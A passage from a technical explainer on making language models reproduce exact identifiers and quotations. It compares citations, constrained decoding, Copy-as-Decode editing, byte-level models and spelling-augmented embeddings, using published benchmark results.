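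Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature for Claude. Software splits plain text into sentences, and Claude's answer includes pointers to them. In the text "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the first sentence covers positions 0 to 20 and the second covers 20 to 36. The software then extracts the sentences Claude pointed to, and customers don't pay for them as output. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* describes SymGen, a 2024 system in which the model's answer can point to a single table cell.

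The model still writes the text next to the citation. If Claude reports the pump's identifier with a citation, the answer could have a wrong digit while the cited sentence has the right one. A program that needs the identifier should therefore take it from the cited sentence. Anthropic guaranteed in May 2026 that every citation points to a real place in the documents, but according to its current documentation, an answer may lack a citation for some fields. Requests for only structured data can produce few citations or none, and scanned pages without extractable text can't be cited.

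### Constrained decoding

Sometimes the model has to write the identifier itself, for example in a form that another system will read. Constrained decoding can at least keep it from writing something malformed. The developer supplies a pattern, such as the arrangement of digits and hyphens in a UUID, or a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of value each one takes. Before picking each token, the software then takes three extra steps:

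1. It works out which tokens could continue a valid output.
2. It blocks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent.

Say the model has correctly written `3f8a1c52-` and the next character should be 9. For simplicity, each token here is one character, and only three have a realistic chance:

| Next character | Model's probability | After blocking |
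|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 93.75% |
| 8 | 6% | 6.25% |
| g | 4% | 0% |

The letter g is not a hexadecimal digit, so the software blocks it, which makes the digit 8 slightly more likely. The 8 fits the pattern as well as the 9 does. The pattern guarantees that the output looks like a UUID, but not that it is the correct one, because about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings fit the pattern.

A list of allowed values gives much stronger protection. Suppose the ward's three pumps have identifiers that begin 3f, 3b and c7, and the schema lists all three. Once the model has written 3f, only one continuation is possible, so the other 34 characters are certain to be right. The model can still choose the wrong pump. If the right pump is missing from the list, the model has to choose a wrong one, unless the developer has included an option such as "none of these".

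OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that a model will not invent a value outside such a list unless it refuses the request or reaches its length limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees valid JSON (a common text format for data) with the required fields and the right types. Support for patterns varies. The documentation for dottxt, a constrained-decoding service, lists UUIDs among the formats the service enforces, while Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists patterns as unsupported.

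Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured the gap between correct form and correct content. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters did 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt, at temperature zero. Without constraints, 78.6 to 100 percent of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. With either Outlines or XGrammar, two constrained-decoding programs, all outputs fitted it.

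The constraint also improved some of the content, making two models write prices as numbers instead of text. But in a task that required a web search and an email, Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema allowed a single request. Llama 3.2 1B requested both and got full marks for an email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan also ignored periods and hyphens when comparing values, so the scores don't reliably measure character-level errors.

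Researchers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema can leave a small model no room to work out its answer, and calls the result "wrong answer, valid schema". *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found no harm when the prompt and expected format stayed the same, and gains of up to 17.4 percent. These findings are compatible because the harm in the first paper comes from the lack of room to reason, which a developer can avoid by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer.

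Rare failures can still be severe. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee who said in 2024 that a confused model may get stuck in a loop, printing technically valid output.

### Copy-as-Decode

Constrained decoding can also make a model copy by reference when it edits a whole document. Suppose the incident report has 40 lines and only the date on line 3 has to change. In *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, April 2026), the model reads the document with line numbers and writes instructions like these, in simplified form:

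```
copy lines 1-2
write "Date: 4 December"
copy lines 4-40
```

At the start of each instruction, the software lets the model choose only to copy, write or stop. Inside a copy instruction, it allows only line numbers and the punctuation around them. The model writes freely only where the text is new. The software then inserts the copied lines and has the model process each range in one pass instead of generating it token by token. On two Qwen2.5 models, this was 6.8 to 303 times as fast as token-by-token generation for ranges of 8 to 512 tokens.

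Liu's most impressive figures assume that the model always chooses the right lines. A program compared each original with the correct result and worked out the ideal instructions:

| Edits | Number | Share of tokens in copied lines | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and technical documents | 154 | 97.8% | 29.0 times |
| Python bug fixes | 164 | 74.1% | 3.4 times |
| JavaScript bug fixes | 164 | 78.8% | 4.2 times |

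Carrying out these instructions reproduced all 482 correct results, apart from a possible line break at the end.

The comparison with search-and-replace also used ideal edits and covered 97 of the cases. Search-and-replace produced the wrong document 11 times because the search text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. Copy-as-Decode and unified diffs made no errors. Copy-as-Decode used 4,401 tokens, slightly fewer than search-and-replace (4,640) and far fewer than rewriting everything (26,729). But search-and-replace software that rejects ambiguous matches would have reported an error in those 11 cases instead of silently producing the wrong document.

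Real models choose lines much less reliably. When Liu randomly moved the start and end of each copied range by at most one line, only 15.5 percent of the results were still correct. In the pump report, "copy lines 5-40" would leave out line 4 without warning, and that line might contain the identifier. Hash-tagged lines would not prevent this if the model chose line 5 and copied its tag correctly.

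Copy-as-Decode is a promising design, but it is not yet a safer way to edit. A small Qwen2.5 model trained on 131 to 385 sets of ideal instructions got 12 to 17 percent of new Python fixes exactly right. Without training, it got none. In a test on four documents, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B made every edit correctly when it rewrote the whole text, but none when it used Copy-as-Decode. Stronger models do better. GPT-5-mini got 80 percent of 131 edits right when it learned the format only from its prompt, while Claude Haiku got 50 percent.

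### Models that retype anyway

A model may retype the text even when it has better tools, as GPT-5.4 did in about half of its DELEGATE-52 edits. The most reliable remedy is to give the model only the label, so it has no identifier to retype. If the model needs to read the original, software can check the finished report and reject it if it contains any UUID or quotation that the software did not insert. Yeung similarly suggests rejecting answers that don't use the quoting system.

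The methods differ considerably in what they cost:

| Method | Delay | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Usually less than retyping a long text | An isolated place to run code, with resource limits and monitoring |
| Label | Almost none for a simple lookup; 0.4 to 4.3 times the usual running time in the system of Cheng and colleagues | A table of labels and values; safeguards if the model can change stored data directly |
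| Inserted quotation | A lookup and slightly more input | Splitting documents sensibly and giving every passage a unique label, even when several have the same title |
| Constrained decoding | XGrammar: 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema. Outlines: 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, and 9 to 13 percent slower output on most models | A schema that the service supports, and an up-to-date list of allowed values |
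| Copy-as-Decode | Potentially much less than rewriting | Access to the model's internal state, new serving software and training in choosing lines |

For an occasional report, the user can do without this engineering by having the model write `[ID]` and `[QUOTE]` as placeholders, then replacing them with both strings pasted from the hospital's records.

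## Models that read letters or bytes

Placeholders keep exact strings away from the model. The opposite approach is to change the model so that it receives every character. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 4719 into the tokens 471 and 9, but a byte model receives the four bytes 34 37 31 39. Changing one digit changes only one byte. The model also writes one byte at a time, so it doesn't have to learn which letters a token number stands for.

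With a character such as 日, the model has to learn that the three bytes E6 97 A5 belong together.

### Longer input and patches

A token averages about four bytes of English, so a 4,000-token document is about 16,000 bytes long. A model that reads bytes has to process four times as many positions as one that reads tokens. Attention, which compares each position with the earlier ones, needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

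Many byte models group bytes into "patches" of roughly a word. A few small layers process the bytes, a large middle section processes one patch at a time, and more small layers turn the result back into bytes. This saves computation, but most of the model no longer works on individual letters.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, measured what grouping costs. They trained models of about 400 million parameters on the same general text, then on exercises from CUTE, a benchmark with tasks such as inserting or swapping letters. In one version the further training consisted only of these exercises, and in the other they made up 1 percent of it:

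| Model | CUTE, exercises only | CUTE, 1% exercises | Relative writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| Byte and word layers alternating | 95.9% | 43.1% | 1.45 |
| Mostly word layers, as in well-known designs | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.87 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.62 |

With few exercises, the third design did worse than one using ordinary tokens, so a model that reads bytes isn't automatically better with letters. Attention mattered most. In a smaller model, switching only the middle layers' attention from words to bytes raised the first score from 0 to 64 percent.

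Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte models without patches, with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. After the same fine-tuning, the byte models scored above 99 percent on CUTE at every size, while the token models scored 70 to 81 percent. The byte models were also better at reading text in images. But they needed much more computation to read the same text, and the token models predicted text better when both types were trained with the same amount of computation. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has a good reason to keep tokens.

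### Converting Olmo into Bolmo

Training a byte model from scratch also means repeating work that developers have already put into token models. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, avoided this by converting two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B. The converted model works as follows:

1. A small network processes the bytes.
2. A boundary predictor divides them into patches.
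3. The original model's layers process the patches.
4. Another small network writes the next bytes and predicts where each new patch ends.

The boundary predictor can look one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. This helps it end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed" but keep "flowers" whole. Earlier designs had to predict whether the patch ended at the "r" without access to the next letter.

In the first stage of training, the original layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the token model on 9.8 billion tokens. The whole model then trains on another 39.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the usual amount. *Nature* published the method in 2026 as "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes", according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

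The training text included letter exercises, so the researchers also gave the original Olmo 3 the same 39.3 billion tokens without converting it. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Tests | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B with extra training | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

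Bolmo gained 19.1 points on character tasks, but the token model gained 15.0 from the extra training alone. Reading bytes therefore accounts for only about four points of Bolmo's gain. Most of the loss in mathematics also came from the extra training.

The small gain in code came from repeated attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Bolmo solved 74.7 percent with 16 tries, compared with 71.1 percent for Olmo 3. On the first try, Bolmo scored lower, at 40.6 percent to Olmo 3's 49.0 percent.

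The 1B model's score on CUTE rose from 27.5 to 60.0 percent. Its average over all tests, including CUTE, barely changed, from 58.3 to 58.2 percent, but without CUTE the average fell from 59.8 to 58.2 percent.

Bolmo 7B generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, the model it is based on. Longer patches make Bolmo faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch.

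### A 27B model without patches

In *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, to read bytes without patches. Its vocabulary of 248,320 entries already included one for each of the 256 possible bytes. They deleted all the longer tokens and kept 384 entries, the 256 bytes plus special and reserved symbols. They left the main layers as they were and retrained the model for about 1,430 GPU-hours on Wikipedia text, dictionary entries for Chinese characters and words, and conversations that the original model had written.

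The byte version handled characters better, especially without thinking:

| Test | Original, no thinking | Bytes, no thinking | Original, thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Chinese character tasks | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Thinking helped the original model more than converting it to bytes did, but thinking can take thousands of tokens per question. The conversion is therefore most useful when the model has to answer immediately. When the model answered without thinking, the conversion raised its accuracy at replacing a letter in an English word from 37.2 to 71.2 percent.

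On tests of competition mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 88.1 to 83.4 percent without thinking and by a similar amount with it. The model also lost knowledge about individual characters. Its accuracy at finding a character pronounced the same as another dropped from 96.5 to 57.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model having to relearn each Chinese character as three bytes.

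The retraining text was only in Chinese and English. In a small test without a thinking step, the byte version could still repeat a sentence exactly in all 22 languages, but it answered a question about a capital city correctly in only 13, so exact copying evidently doesn't depend on being able to use the language. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, for example, it answered "Hindi".

The main drawback is speed. On the same graphics processor, output fell by more than three quarters, from 33.1 to 7.7 Chinese characters per second and from 115.4 to 24.3 English ones. The wait before the first output for a Chinese text of 65,536 bytes rose from 4.5 to 29.6 seconds.

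### New ways to fail

A byte model writes 日 as three bytes and can get any of them wrong. If it writes E6 97 A6 instead of E6 97 A5, the result is 旦 ("dawn"), and the error is silent because 旦 is a valid character. Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind, such as a multiplication sign that became a geometric symbol.

Other wrong bytes produce invalid UTF-8, which usually appears on screen as a replacement symbol. The researchers added a filter that blocks any byte that can't come next in a valid character. In one configuration, the filter received each byte one step late and blocked the correct ones, so almost all the output was replacement symbols. The researchers first thought the model had failed to learn Chinese.

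Models that read tokens can also produce invalid UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is always possible if the vocabulary contains tokens that are only parts of characters, as GPT-4o's does. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four languages. Its general text prediction leveled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but it needed 4.2 billion to write valid UTF-8 reliably. It did worse on rare characters, which are common in personal names.

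The 27B byte model also tends to repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues found repeated phrases in 46 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for a commercial model on the same questions. With thinking, 43 of 100 answers on one CUTE task and 53 of 100 on another ran until they reached the length limit.

The usual remedy for repetition lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With only 256 possible byte values, nearly all the common ones appear within a few steps, so the penalty affects them all about equally. Training the model to avoid repetition worked better but harmed other abilities. In one attempt, the model's score on 300 mathematics problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 percent, and an extra training step raised it only to 92.7 percent.

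### Adding letters to tokens

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the tokens and add their spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) added it to the embedding, the model's first representation of a token. They averaged the usual embedding with one built from the token's first 16 bytes, each marked with its position. The input stays the same length, so this adds almost no computation.

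They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text, one with the change and one without:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Counting improved by 14.8 points, probably because the new embedding adds up information from all the letters in a token. When asked to reverse "wheat", the models wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversal takes a procedure as well as knowledge of the letters. The model has to start at the last letter, keep its place while moving backward, and choose output tokens that spell "taehw". The added spelling information applies only to its input. The reversal test had 100 words, and larger models might do better.

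The 27B conversion shows more clearly that a model can spell a word correctly and still fail to manipulate its letters. Both versions spelled every CUTE word correctly, but without thinking, the original swapped two letters correctly only 11.0 percent of the time and the byte version 22.5 percent. In the Chinese reversal task, thinking raised the original's score from 6 to 59 percent and the byte version's from 25.5 to 93 percent. Direct access to characters makes the procedure easier, but the model still has to carry it out, and writing down the steps helps a great deal. These results therefore give some support to both sides of the dispute over tokenization.

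Spelling information may also make models less sensitive to typos. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which adds byte information in a different way, a typo changed the model's predictions 7.6 percent less than with ordinary embeddings. That result comes from a single training run.

### Does practice on letters transfer?

Olmo 3's extra training is the best evidence on whether ordinary models can learn these skills from exercises. Only 0.04 percent of the training text was tasks such as spelling, reversing and swapping letters, all in English. The token model's score on EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE, still rose from 55.1 to 69.2 percent, so the skill transferred to other languages.

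The letter exercises did not appear to help with practical work. The same model got slightly worse at code and clearly worse at mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues did not test the exercises separately, so the rest of the training text may have caused those losses and hidden a small benefit from the exercises.

Models can also be trained on text whose words are split into tokens in varying ways. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a small model trained this way improved from 29.3 to 41.5 percent on questions with keyboard typos and from 16.7 to 27.8 percent on questions with different date formats. Its overall score on normally tokenized text fell from 37.5 to 36.2 percent. The gains are relevant to messy documents, but answering a question about a date is easier than copying the date exactly.

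*Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) builds such practice into the first round of training by turning ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, including counting all the characters in a passage. A more direct test of transfer would be to train a model only on the basic skills that Hou and colleagues list for each of their practical tasks, then check whether it improves on the full tasks. Ciphers, for example, need spelling and substitution, while tree diagrams need letter positions and token lengths.

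### Errors that remain with bytes

A byte model can still write 4718 instead of 4719, because both are valid and it chooses each digit by probability. To copy a 36-character UUID, it has to make 36 correct choices in a row.

Reading bytes made little difference when the model copied short strings. Zhang and colleagues had both versions of the 27B model copy 12,126 Chinese characters in groups of 20, then copy them again in a different order. Of the 24,252 characters, the original version got three wrong and the byte version got one wrong. In every error, the model wrote a similar-looking or neighboring character.

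Long repetitive strings may even become harder for a byte model. If a tokenizer groups a run of b's in fours, a byte model has to track its position among four times as many identical items. The conversion also kept the original position encoding, so it does not fix the problem that 2D position encoding addresses.

A byte model receives different bytes for Latin a (61) and Cyrillic а (D0 B0), so it has the information to copy the right one. But it can't control what happens to its output afterward, and PowerShell 5.1 would strip the quotation marks from its commands too.
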